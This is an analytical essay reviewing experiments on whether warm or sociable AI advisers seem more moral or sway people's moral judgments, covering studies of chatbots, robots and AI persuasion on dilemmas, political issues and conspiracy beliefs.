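Two assistants could give the same verdict, for the same reasons, on every moral question, even if one is warm and the other plain. If moral judgment means reaching good verdicts for good reasons, theirs is equally good, and a user who trusts the warm one's judgment more is making a mistake. The warm assistant is better at telling a frightened man that he should confess to a wrong, and one could count that skill as part of good judgment. The skill gives him a reason to prefer the warm assistant's company or its help with his apology, but no further reason to believe that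 he should confess.

The example has a limit, because real users never know that two assistants would always agree. They see a few answers and have to guess how good the rest will be. For that purpose, warmth doesn't have to be part of good judgment. It only has to be more common among assistants with good judgment than among those without it, and the rule for updating a probability on new evidence makes this exact:

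odds after hearing warmth = odds before × (share of good advisers who are warm / share of poor advisers who are warm)

If the two shares are equal, warmth is no evidence at all. With invented numbers, and assuming that half of all advisers have good moral judgment:

| Situation | Good advisers who are warm | Poor advisers who are warm | Chance that a warm adviser is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose manner reflects their character | 80% | 40% | 67% |
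| AIs whose tone is unrelated to their judgment | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| AIs whose developers get both right or neither | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| AIs whose judgment suffers from training for warmth | 80% | 90% | 47% |

The third row gives the best argument for treating warmth as evidence of good judgment. A developer who cares about users may work on both an assistant's manner and its judgment. In its constitution for Claude, for example, Anthropic asks for warmth and honesty. If developers who neglect manner also tend to neglect judgment, a warm assistant is somewhat more likely than a plain one to give good advice.

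This reply depends on facts about the industry, and there are reasons to doubt that those facts support it. Sounding kind is much easier than judging well, so a careless developer can copy a careful one's tone without taking the same care. A friendly product may also sell better, which gives both kinds of developer a motive to make one. As more of them do, the third row turns into the second. The fourth row is also possible, since training a model for warmth can make it less accurate.

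Users can get better evidence of an assistant's moral judgment than its warmth. They can check whether its factual claims are true, whether it raises considerations against its own verdict, and whether it gives the same answer when they describe the situation from the other person's side. Warmth is most useful as evidence when users have no other, and it should add very little once they have made these checks.

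### What people infer from a likeable machine

People may draw moral conclusions from warmth, whether or not it is good evidence for them. In *Just like a Human?*, Plagge and Jucks (2025) tested whether kindness makes people think a chatbot means well. They asked 307 students in Germany to read a description of Ellie, a university advice chatbot. In half of the descriptions, Ellie had an "empathetic, warm, and trustworthy personality" and aimed to support users compassionately. They also varied whether the language was humanlike or technical.

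The students then rated Ellie's benevolence on a seven-point scale. Without the lines about kindness, the average was 4.29 for the humanlike description and 4.54 for the technical one. With those lines, the averages were 4.89 and 4.87. The lines about kindness accounted for about 7% of the variation in the ratings, while humanlike language had no significant effect.

The students read that Ellie was kind but never saw anything it wrote. Rating it as more benevolent was a small step from that description and partly repeated it. When a chatbot says "I'm sorry, this sounds like a horrible week", the user has to infer for himself that it is kind. Plagge and Jucks cite earlier studies in which people who found a chatbot polite also tended to rate it as more benevolent. Their own result is more relevant to ethics than it first appears, because their measure of benevolence asked students how ethical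 and moral the chatbot was, as well as how considerate and responsible. But the total score combines these ratings, so we can't tell from it whether the students thought Ellie was more moral or just more polite.

The survey by Liew and colleagues, published in September 2026, deals directly with AI as a moral adviser. Most of the 758 respondents were Malaysian students, and two thirds were aged 18 to 20. The dilemmas included abortion, sexual consent and conflicts between religion and personal choice. Respondents rated chatbots in general, such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

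The standardized coefficient linking likeability to perceived morality was 0.209, which the researchers classify as a small effect. If two respondents agreed on the other traits in the model but one rated chatbots' likeability a standard deviation higher, that respondent tended to rate chatbots' morality about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. Perceived intelligence had almost the same coefficient, 0.198. Likeability had no detectable link (−0.002) with perceived agency, meaning how far respondents thought chatbots act on their own intentions.

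This pattern is odd if people treat warmth as a sign of good intentions, because someone who finds a chatbot likeable should then also be inclined to think that it has intentions. The respondents' ratings look more like a halo effect, in which a good impression of one trait spreads to unrelated ones. But someone could also think that a chatbot can tell right from wrong because its developers built it well, without believing that it has a will of its own, and likeability might be a sign of good design.

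A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and general enthusiasm for chatbots may also have raised both ratings. Controlling for respondents' trust in AI barely changed the results, which is some evidence that enthusiasm isn't the whole explanation. The more serious limit is that respondents only imagined asking for advice, so the coefficient of 0.209 doesn't measure how far a likeable chatbot would move anyone's judgment.

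Experiments with robots come closer, because participants judged particular decisions. *Moral Uncanny Valley* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis, 2021) presented dilemmas in which someone must choose whether to sacrifice one person to save others. Each dilemma appeared beside a picture of whoever had made the choice: a man, Honda's plainly mechanical Asimo, or one of two eerie robots with nearly human faces. Participants rated how moral the decision was from 1 to 7. The same decisions got lower ratings when an eerie robot had made them, both among 150 visitors to a Finnish library (p = .02) and among 398 people online (p = .003).

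A feature that had nothing to do with the reasons for a decision changed how moral it seemed. But this does not show that likeability makes moral judgments more acceptable. Asimo's decisions were rated about as moral as the man's, and the creepier of the two eerie robots was not rated significantly worse than the other. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people may have reacted to their uncertainty about whether they were looking at a person or a machine. A text-only assistant has no face to cause this uncertainty.

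A follow-up, *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023), showed 624 people photographs of a man or one of four robots, this time with the whole body visible. Creepy robots again got lower ratings for sacrificing one person to save others, but when they refused, they got higher ratings than the man or a robot that wasn't creepy. A second experiment, with 221 people and computer-generated faces that had failed to seem eerie in earlier research, found no effect of appearance.

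The reversal may have happened because people expected less of the creepy robots. Before reading the dilemmas, participants had rated how moral each figure looked, and the creepy robots exceeded those expectations by the most when they refused to sacrifice anyone. If tone creates expectations in the same way, the man might give a cold assistant more credit than a warm one for urging him to protect his colleague, because he would not have expected the cold one to care.

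## Experiments that vary the warmth of an AI adviser

In four recent experiments, researchers varied how warm or sociable an AI adviser sounded. None found that warmth alone made people accept more of its advice, and in one it made the adviser less persuasive. But these experiments are small or only partly about morality. In the one closest to the case of the man at work, participants did not rate the chatbot designed to sound warm as warmer.

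### Four moral dilemmas and three tones

In *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University (Oleksa, 2026), 108 people judged four moral dilemmas, discussed each one with a chatbot and then judged it again. In one dilemma, a junior accountant finds that her boss has been under-reporting expenses, by about 3% of quarterly profit, to make profits look higher. The boss is her mentor and helped her get hired. If she reported it, she would probably lose her job and hurt the boss's career, and the practice might continue anyway. Saying nothing would leave the firm's other stakeholders misled. Participants answered on a slider from 0 (definitely stay silent) to 100 (definitely report it) and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

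The other dilemmas were how to divide an inheritance between a son who had nursed his father and a daughter who lived abroad, whether to tell a friend before the wedding about their partner's suspected infidelity, and which of two patients should get the only intensive care bed.

The chatbot, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, argued for a position 15 to 20 points from the participant's own. In Sarah's case it always argued in the direction of reporting, so someone who answered 40 would hear a case for about 60, and someone who answered 60 would hear one for about 80. The experiment therefore measured whether people would shift in a given direction, not whether they would accept one fixed verdict.

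Oleksa varied the tone through the chatbot's instructions. The formal version avoided "I" and "you" and expressed no emotion. The warm version addressed the participant directly in a caring tone, and its instructions included a reminder that warmth does not mean agreement. A third version described the dilemma as something "we" were working out together. In an invented example, the formal chatbot might write that "the case for 60 rests on the people whom the accounts mislead", and the warm one that "you're weighing a real debt to a mentor against harm to people Sarah will never meet, and I come down at 60". The difference is slight, partly because the warm chatbot was instructed not to open by declaring empathy.

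Before the main experiment, Oleksa piloted the procedure with 12 people and a chatbot that never changed its position. Participants moved away from its advice in about 27% of the 45 judgments. They called it stubborn, and one wrote, "If you're being stubborn, then I'll be stubborn too." This looks like reactance, but the pilot had no more flexible chatbot for comparison, so it can't show that stubbornness was the cause. Oleksa then considered having the chatbot concede a little on every turn, but decided that it would seem to have no position. In the final version, the chatbot could move by up to 5 points, once per dilemma, and only if the participant raised a new consideration that weakened its case.

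The main results were:

| Chatbot's style | People | Average weight of advice | Perceived warmth (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 37 | 0.194 | 4.37 |
| Warm | 37 | 0.259 | 4.04 |
| "We" | 34 | 0.141 | 4.16 |

On average, people moved about a fifth of the way toward the chatbot's position. They moved further with the warm chatbot than with the formal one by an average of 6.5% of the distance, or 1.3 points on the slider when the advice was 20 points away. The differences between the three styles were not significant (p = .254).

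The sample was too small for this result to rule out much. The averages and their spread give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.08 to 0.21 for the warm chatbot's advantage. At the top of that range, warmth would double the weight people gave to the advice, and at the bottom it would reduce that weight. An experiment would need roughly 350 people in each group, almost ten times as many as Oleksa had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.065.

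The last column shows a bigger problem. After the fourth dilemma, participants rated how warm, good-natured and sincere the chatbot was, as a manipulation check. The chatbot instructed to be warm scored slightly lower than the formal one, though not significantly so. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when people feel that an adviser is warm. It shows only what happened after instructing a chatbot to be warm in this way, although that is the choice a developer makes.

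The warm instructions did make people talk more to the chatbot. Participants had a median of three conversational turns with the warm chatbot and one with the formal one, and they wrote about two and a half times as many words to the warm one in total. But people who took more turns did not move further toward the advice. A company that judged its chatbot by how long people talked to it could easily mistake longer conversations for influence.

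Most of the warm chatbot's small advantage came from Sarah's case, where the average weight of advice was 0.62 for the warm version and 0.33 for the formal one. In the wedding dilemma, the two averages were almost identical. In the inheritance dilemma, neither version changed people's judgments much, perhaps because most already thought the son deserved more and the chatbot argued for a more even split.

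The measure also works worst in Sarah's case, because the slider ends at 100. Someone who started at 95 could only receive 100 as advice, so moving 5 points counted as full acceptance. Oleksa had to leave out 33 of the 108 answers to this dilemma because the participants had started at 100 and could not move higher. A few people near the end of the scale could have changed a group's average considerably.

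### Praise and emojis in a dispute with experts

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) used a warm tone that was much easier to notice. They told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts had assessed the project and recommended setting aside money for its risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They did this before and after putting questions to an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

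This was not a moral dilemma, although it resembled one in that neither side had a correct answer. The participants had no earlier opinion about the city and nothing to lose. The experiment is most useful as a test of whether warmth itself makes an AI more persuasive, because the assistant used the same pre-written counterarguments in every version.

The warm assistant praised the user's question, for example with "Great question", and added emojis. The researchers also varied whether the assistant tailored its answers. The tailored versions mentioned the participant's job, studies or hobbies and explained the arguments with analogies from them. This table shows how many points of confidence in the experts people lost after talking to each version, so higher numbers mean that the assistant was more persuasive:

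| Tone | Not tailored | Tailored |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.5 | 4.4 |
| Warm | 4.0 | 8.2 |

Without tailoring, the warm assistant was about 7 points less persuasive than the neutral one, a statistically significant difference. With tailoring, it was about 4 points more persuasive, which could easily be chance (p = .235). The effect of warmth depended significantly on whether the answers were tailored (interaction p = .014). Averaged over both kinds of answer, warmth had no detectable effect (p = .431).

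This result applies to answers with nothing personal in them, so it doesn't show that warmth makes an AI less persuasive in general. Assistants such as ChatGPT can now store information about their users and refer to it. The warm and tailored version is the most like a friendly assistant with a memory, and it was not significantly more or less persuasive than the plain assistant.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references suit a warm assistant but seem out of place from a neutral one, which might explain why tailoring hurt the neutral assistant. They also suggest that emojis may have made the warm assistant seem less competent, or that its praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade. These explanations are plausible but untested, because they did not ask participants whether the answers seemed unnatural or manipulative.

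The warm answers were also easier to read than the neutral ones, though equally long. After adjusting for readability, the estimated effect of warmth without tailoring shrank by about a third and was no longer significant (p = .263). Adjusting for length alone did not change it. Because the warm instructions themselves made the answers easier to read, a statistical adjustment can't separate warmth from readability or show that readability was the real cause. The interaction between warmth and tailoring remained significant after adjusting for both readability and length.

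The effect on confidence did not carry over to decisions. Without tailoring, 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the neutral assistant, compared with 58% for the warm one. Each group had only about 70 such people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points. It also had no group that reconsidered the budget without an assistant, so we can't tell exactly how many people changed their minds because of the assistant's arguments. But fewer than 10% of the people who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it.

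Warmth did not significantly change people's trust in the assistant either. The researchers measured two kinds of trust, which had opposite links with persuasion. People who thought the assistant was honest and unbiased tended to lose more confidence in the experts. Among people with equal levels of that kind of trust, those who felt secure and comfortable relying on the assistant tended to lose less. Participants gave these ratings after their final decision, so the ratings may reflect the decision rather than explain it. Still, they don't support the idea that a comforting assistant persuades people by making them feel safe.

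### A sociable robot in a hospital

People may react differently to warmth when a decision is a moral one. Arlinghaus, Straßmann and Dix tested this in *A Robot's Moral Advice Is Not Appreciated* (2024), an online experiment in German. They showed 317 people a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, giving advice on one of three hospital decisions. The least morally charged was which X-ray machine to buy, and Pepper recommended the one that would pay for itself soonest. The next was which ventilators to buy with €60,000, and Pepper recommended the offer that would save the most people. The most morally charged was which of three patients should get an intensive care bed, and Pepper recommended the one with the best chance of survival.

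The robot Pepper spoke in either a functional or a social style. In the functional style, it used rational arguments in impersonal language. In the social style, it disclosed things about itself, gave emotional details and said "we". In a pretest with 23 people, the social versions came across as more social.

Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were in their decision, how helpful the advice was and how much their decision had depended on it. The robot's style had no detectable effect on these ratings (p = .761), but the type of decision had a large effect. When participants were choosing a patient rather than an X-ray machine, they rated their dependence on the robot's advice 43 points lower and its helpfulness 39 points lower.

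This gap can't be attributed to morality alone. Calculation can show which machine pays for itself soonest but not who should get a bed, and people may be less willing to leave any question that calculation can't settle to a robot. Even so, the robot's sociability did not noticeably reduce their reluctance.

A longer paper on the same experiment, *Increased morality through social communication or decision situation* (2024), also reports that people followed the robot's recommendation about equally often whether its style was social or functional. They rated the social robot as more human and more moral than the functional one, but not more likable, trustworthy or intelligent.

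Participants who thought the robot was more moral followed its advice less often, which surprised Arlinghaus and colleagues. If a sociable manner persuades people by making the adviser seem good, these participants should have followed the advice more often. One possible reason is that people thought the robot was more moral in the moral situations, where they also followed its advice less, so the type of decision might explain some of the link.

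The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of warmth. Its social style was more emotional and its functional style more rational, so the robot's reasons may have changed along with its tone. Participants also saw the advice before making any decision, so those who chose what the robot advised may already have held that view.

### Whether the tone suits the stakes

In a study published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao compared moral dilemmas with low and high stakes. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports on the study and quotes Zhang. The researchers recruited 447 people in China, most of them young, urban and university-educated. Each had a twenty-turn conversation about personal stress with either a warm chatbot, which was supportive and used emojis, or a competent one, which was formal,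 logical and efficient.

Participants then read a dilemma that involved either non-lethal harm or a matter of life and death. In its pre-written answer, the chatbot either accepted a smaller harm to prevent a larger one (the utilitarian answer) or refused to cause any harm (the rule-based answer). Participants rated how trustworthy the chatbot was, how capable of deliberate moral choice it seemed, and how much it seemed to feel moral emotions such as concern and sympathy.

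The chatbot's style alone had little effect on whether people saw it as a moral agent or as having moral emotions, because its effect depended on the stakes. When the stakes were low, people tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy and more capable of moral emotion. When lives were at risk, they attributed more moral agency and moral emotion to the competent chatbot, especially if it gave the utilitarian answer. Zhang suggests that people want a careful, reasoned reply to a grave question and that a friendly tone may not suit it.

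The man's problem at work is serious to him, but nobody will die, so it is closer to the cases in which warmth improved people's impression of the chatbot. By the same reasoning, warm wording might not improve his impression of an assistant if he asked whether to turn off his father's life support.

These results show only people's impressions of the chatbot. The researchers did not measure whether its verdict changed anyone's view of the dilemma. They also did not include a neutral chatbot, so if people preferred the warm one at low stakes, they may have liked its warmth or found the formal one cold. The experiment combined two styles, two levels of stakes and two kinds of verdict. An even split would put about 56 people in each of the eight combinations, which is a small number for detecting a pattern that depends on all three factors.

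Unexpectedly, people also thought the chatbot had slightly more moral emotion when it accepted harm to one person to save others than when it refused. Zhang suggests that participants saw this as concern for the people who would be saved. If so, an AI's apparent warmth depends partly on what it recommends, and experimenters who compare different verdicts can't treat warmth as only a matter of tone.

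### People who are unsure of their answer

Warmth could affect some people even if its average effect is close to zero. An adviser's tone may sway people who are torn, while people who are certain of their answer have little use for any adviser. This would fit theories of persuasion in which a speaker's qualities matter most when people can't settle a question from the arguments.

Oleksa looked for this by dividing participants according to how confident they had been before seeing the advice:

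| Initial confidence | Formal | Warm | "We" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half (53 people) | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Upper half (55 people) | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The weight of advice was 0.17 higher with the warm chatbot than with the formal one among less confident people (p = .031), but almost the same among more confident people. If this is right, warmth most influences the people who are least able to judge the advice for themselves. That would worry a developer more than a small effect on everyone.

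But the evidence for it is weak. Oleksa made about sixteen comparisons between subgroups, and this result would not be significant after correcting for that number. If warmth had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one of them would more likely than not be significant by chance.

The "less confident" group also included many people who were fairly sure of themselves, because the dividing line was 8.25 out of 10. With the formal chatbot, this group gave the advice less weight than confident people did (0.11 against 0.26), although one might expect less confident people to give advice more weight. Part of the warm chatbot's advantage therefore comes from an unexpectedly low figure for the formal one, which a larger experiment might not find again.

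Research on factual questions offers some support for the idea. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied people who used a chatbot to search for information and could check its answers. Some always checked and others never did. Warmth increased agreement with the chatbot's incorrect answers. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan and colleagues describe this influence as subtle and indirect, and say it appeared mainly when people were uncertain.

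Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that warmth bypasses people's scrutiny. But it involved facts, and the man at work can't look up whether he should confess the way people can look up a fact. Also, more agreement with wrong answers would show that people had become less discerning only if agreement with correct answers rose by less.

Arlinghaus and colleagues found that people who were less confident in their decision did not report relying more on the robot's advice. But the researchers measured confidence after the robot gave its advice, and the advice may have changed it. They also did not report whether the sociable style worked better on people who were unsure.

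An experimenter could settle the question by making people more or less certain instead of sorting them by how certain they already are. For example, some participants could read extra facts that make Sarah's case easier to judge, while others read facts that make it harder. If warmth had more influence on the second group, differences between confident and unconfident people could not explain the result.

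### How warm a "neutral" chatbot already seems

Participants seem to find even the plain version of the adviser somewhat warm, although most of these experiments are designed as if it weren't. Oleksa's formal chatbot scored 4.37 out of 7 for warmth, above the midpoint of 4, even though it could not say "I" or "you" or express any care. The neutral assistants in the flood-barrier experiment scored 4.49 on a similar scale.

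Developers train language models to be helpful and pleasant, and Oleksa suggests that some of this comes through even under instructions to be neutral. People who use chatbots often may have come to expect a friendly tone and no longer notice it. Participants may also rate any polite and useful program slightly above the middle of the scale, whether or not they find it warm.

If the plain version is already warm, these experiments compare a friendly chatbot with a slightly friendlier one, so they test only whether extra warmth makes a difference. If most of the effect comes from making a cold adviser friendly, all four experiments could show no effect even though the tone of today's assistants has a large influence on their users.

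This can't explain every result. In the flood-barrier experiment, the warm assistants scored 5.41 for warmth, nearly a point higher than the neutral ones. That gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation is a clear difference in perceived warmth, yet warmth made the untailored assistant less persuasive.

A colder comparison would help, and Oleksa recommends one for future experiments. But if the cold chatbot is rude, people may reject its advice because it has insulted them, as they may have done with the unpleasant speakers in older persuasion experiments. An experiment with a curt but polite chatbot, an ordinary one and an extra warm one could separate the effect of the warmth assistants already have from the effect of adding more.

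### Different kinds of warmth, and no weak arguments

The experiments also gave people very different things under the name of warmth:

| Experiment | Warm or social version | Comparison | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oleksa | Caring tone, speaks to "you" | Formal and impersonal | Moral judgment before and after |
| Yazan and colleagues | Praise for the question, emojis | Neutral | Confidence in experts and decision, before and after |
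| Arlinghaus and colleagues | Self-disclosure, emotional detail, "we" | Functional | Decision and ratings after the advice |
| Zhang and Zhao | Empathy, support, emojis | Formal and logical | Ratings of the chatbot |

When these experiments disagree, it may be because they tested different things. Praise that annoys someone assessing a flood budget might comfort someone who is ashamed of what he has done. A sympathetic sentence shows some attention to his particular problem, while "Great question" would suit any question. Arlinghaus and colleagues counted the word "we" as part of being social, whereas Oleksa tested it separately from warmth and found that it had the lowest weight of advice of the three styles, though the difference was not significant.

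Formality doesn't always reduce acceptance either. Oleksa describes a 2025 thesis by Novin Hashemi in which formal language made people more likely to accept an AI agent's advice, because it seemed polite and provoked less resistance. An experiment that compares warm with formal language may therefore be comparing two ways of being likeable.

All four experiments were also single, brief sessions, so they can't show how regular use changes the effect of an assistant's warmth. Participants in the flood-barrier experiment typically finished in about 12 minutes, and the conversation about stress in Zhang and Zhao's experiment took about six. People who talk to the same assistant every day may become attached to it, which could give its advice more weight. But they may also see it make mistakes, or learn that it is equally kind about everything, and begin to ignore its tone.

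The largest gap is that none of the four experiments compared good arguments with poor ones in both a warm and a plain tone. Yazan and colleagues kept the arguments the same, which is the right way to isolate the effect of tone but doesn't measure how well people tell good arguments from poor ones. Oleksa fixed the chatbot's position but let the model write its own reasons, so the arguments in the warm and formal versions may have differed in quality.

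Adding poor arguments would take far more participants, because the experimenter would need to detect a change in the gap between two acceptance rates, which is harder than detecting a difference between two groups. If people's scores varied as much as they did in Oleksa's experiment, and each person saw only one tone and one quality of argument, detecting a change of 0.065 in that gap would take about 2,800 people. Having each person judge both good and poor arguments would reduce that number.

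## How AI moral advice persuades without extra warmth

Even Oleksa's formal chatbot moved people toward its position, so something other than added warmth must have persuaded them. People facing a hard choice may be relieved to get any answer. A chatbot can also supply facts and considerations they had not thought of. To the extent that relief and new information explain the shift, liking the chatbot explains less of it.

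### Advice without reasons

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether chatbots influence moral judgments because they give reasons. They asked 1,269 people about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Before answering, each participant read advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022, when it would argue for either answer. Some saw the verdict with several sentences of argument, and others saw only the one-sentence verdict. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser.

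This table shows how many people then thought it right to push the stranger:

| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, verdict only | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, verdict only | 78% | 19% |

The verdict made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points, and adding an argument did not significantly change its influence. For ChatGPT, the gap between the two kinds of advice was 11 points smaller with an argument than without one. Allowing for sampling error, the argument could have widened the gap by about 3 points at most.

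An adviser has little opportunity to be charming in a single sentence. Krügel and colleagues suggest that the dilemma itself explains the result. Both options are bad, choosing between them is distressing, and advice offers an easy way to avoid that distress. People follow the advice and afterwards tell themselves that it was plausible or that the adviser had authority.

The evidence for this comes from ratings participants gave after their judgments. They rated advice with an argument about 0.65 points more plausible than a bare verdict on a scale from 0 to 6, but did not follow it more often. They thought ChatGPT had less moral authority than the moral adviser, but its advice influenced them about as much. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* (Böhm, Jörling and colleagues, 2023) found something similar with advice on everyday goals such as saving money or quitting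 smoking. People who knew that an AI had written the advice thought its author less competent, but were no less willing to follow the advice.

Among people who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated the same words as more plausible than those who thought it came from a moral adviser. Krügel and colleagues interpret this as rationalization, in which people make up for ChatGPT's lack of authority by crediting it with better reasoning. But ChatGPT's ratings may also have been higher because people expected little of a chatbot and were pleasantly surprised.

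People may have followed the advice to escape the dilemma, but the researchers did not measure distress or relief, so this explanation remains a guess. The published version of the paper, *Justification optional*, says only that advice "might" offer an escape. Participants could also have supplied the argument for pushing themselves, since the problem already states that it would save five lives at the loss of one. Or they may have taken the verdict as a hint about what most people think.

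Every participant received advice, so the experiment can't show exactly how far each verdict moved people from what they would otherwise have said. Most people in other studies reject pushing the stranger, so the advice to push probably had the larger effect. The researchers also excluded anyone who could not correctly identify the adviser and the advice afterwards, which probably makes the influence look larger than it would be among people who read carelessly.

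The relief explanation fits one difference from Oleksa's thesis, where participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice and then moved only a fifth of the way toward it. Someone who has already chosen has less need for relief from the decision. But the dilemmas and scales also differed, so a proper test would give the same advice to some people before they answer and to others afterwards.

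If a verdict without reasons persuades people as well as one with reasons, they are probably not examining the reasons much. The worry about warm assistants is that warmth lets their advice escape scrutiny, but in a dilemma like this, people may not scrutinize the advice much even without the warmth.

### Chatbots that push in opposite directions

A conversation gives a chatbot more opportunity to influence someone than a single message does. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). In one, a manager promoted a relative who performed poorly. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and secretly tried to change their rating. For the other four, it talked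 about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

If someone's first rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency by raising points such as the person's motives or the pressure they were under. If it was below 5, the chatbot argued for strictness by pointing to the harm or to the duties of the person's role. These are the average ratings for the 26 people who experienced both kinds of persuasion and returned two weeks later:

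| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Unrelated chat | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Participants liked the persuading chatbot and the chatty one about equally (p = .119), so liking probably doesn't explain why only the persuading one changed people's ratings. However, the instructions for both chatbots began by describing them as "empathetic". Because both were roughly equally likeable, the experiment doesn't test whether a disliked chatbot would have persuaded people less.

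The equal ratings do not support Teng and colleagues' further conclusion that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, because people can like a chatbot and still see what it is trying to do. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, but it is unclear what being convincing means for a chatbot that talks about cats. Asking participants whether they thought the chatbot was steering them would have tested the conclusion directly.

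The paper's claim that the effect grew stronger over two weeks is doubtful. The largest effect size at follow-up is 2.069 in the abstract and 2.269 in the text, and neither fits the other results. A standardized effect above 2 among 26 people would produce a p-value far smaller than the reported .008. The 2.269 appears to be the standard deviation of people's changes, because using it that way reproduces the p-value almost exactly. The effect size would then be the average change divided by that figure, or 1.48 / 2.269 = 0.65. The same correction reduces the effect just after the conversation from 1.576 to 0.79. On these figures, the effect was still substantial but did not strengthen. The average rating moved slightly further between the two measurements, but not significantly.

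It is also unclear how much of the change at two weeks was due to persuasion. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give one nearer the middle next time, and the chatbot always pushed toward the middle. Teng and colleagues checked for this using acts that people had rated equally high or low at the start but had not discussed. Those ratings did not change significantly just after the chat, which suggests that this tendency does not explain the immediate effect. By the follow-up, however, the high ratings had fallen too. The study also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so it can't rule out that five minutes of thinking about both sides would have moderated people's ratings without any steering.

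*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence that a chatbot's influence can last. The researchers built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from overall consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

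In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would bring a large benefit, and in the other half it would bring a smaller one. Comparing the two halves gives separate scores for the tendencies to judge by consequences and by rules:

consequence score = share of harmful acts rejected when the benefit is small − share rejected when it is large

rule score = share rejected when the benefit is large / (1 − consequence score)

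Someone who rejects 90% of the harmful acts with small benefits and 60% of those with large ones has a consequence score of 0.30 and a rule score of 0.60 / 0.70, or about 0.86.

Each chatbot raised the score that matched its principles and left the other about the same. Just after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rule score and 0.98 on the consequence score. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Because the chatbots shared a model and differed in the principles they argued from, their likeability is unlikely to explain why the groups moved toward different principles.

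Lyu and colleagues describe this as deep internalization. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their answers. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the influence spread to other questions. After the dilemmas, participants rated 11 proposed policies, including compulsory organ donation and restrictions on owning guns. The rule-based chatbot raised people's rule scores, and people with higher rule scores were less willing to vote for all 11 policies. The consequence-based chatbot had no comparable indirect effect on voting willingness. This is some evidence of a wider change in outlook, although rule scores and voting willingness could be correlated for other reasons.

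### Facts against rapport

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared different ways of persuading, which neither of these experiments did. It was also much larger, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that argued for it. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. One told the model to rely on facts and evidence, and another to rely on stories. A "deep canvassing" instruction told it to draw out the person's own views before arguing, and a "moral reframing" one told it to appeal to the person's values. The basic instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible.

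The models moved people 8.34 points further than a group that had no persuasive conversation when given the basic instruction, and 10.60 points further when instructed to use facts. The next-best strategy beat the basic instruction by 1.37 points, so storytelling gained at most that much. Deep canvassing and moral reframing did significantly worse than the basic instruction.

Deep canvassing is the closest of these strategies to building rapport, but it isn't the same as warmth, since a model can ask about someone's views in a flat tone or list statistics in a friendly one. Listening also takes up turns that the model could have used to present evidence. The result suggests that listening is a poor substitute for facts in a short conversation, but it doesn't show whether a friendly tone would make the facts more persuasive.

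Models that made more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between the experiment's conditions. People may have weighed the claims, or they may have been impressed by their number. Chaiken's comparison of six arguments with two had the same ambiguity.

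When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it gave more information and became more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Fabrication did not explain the gain, since a model explicitly told to make up information was no more persuasive. Still, participants evidently did not discount the extra claims enough to cancel their effect. More information can therefore make people more likely to accept what an AI says without making them better at judging it, and warmth might do the same.

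### Taking away the facts or the friendliness

Experiments in which an AI argues against conspiracy theories have removed its facts and its friendliness separately. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), about 2,000 believers talked with GPT-4 Turbo, which used evidence to counter each person's reasons for believing. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

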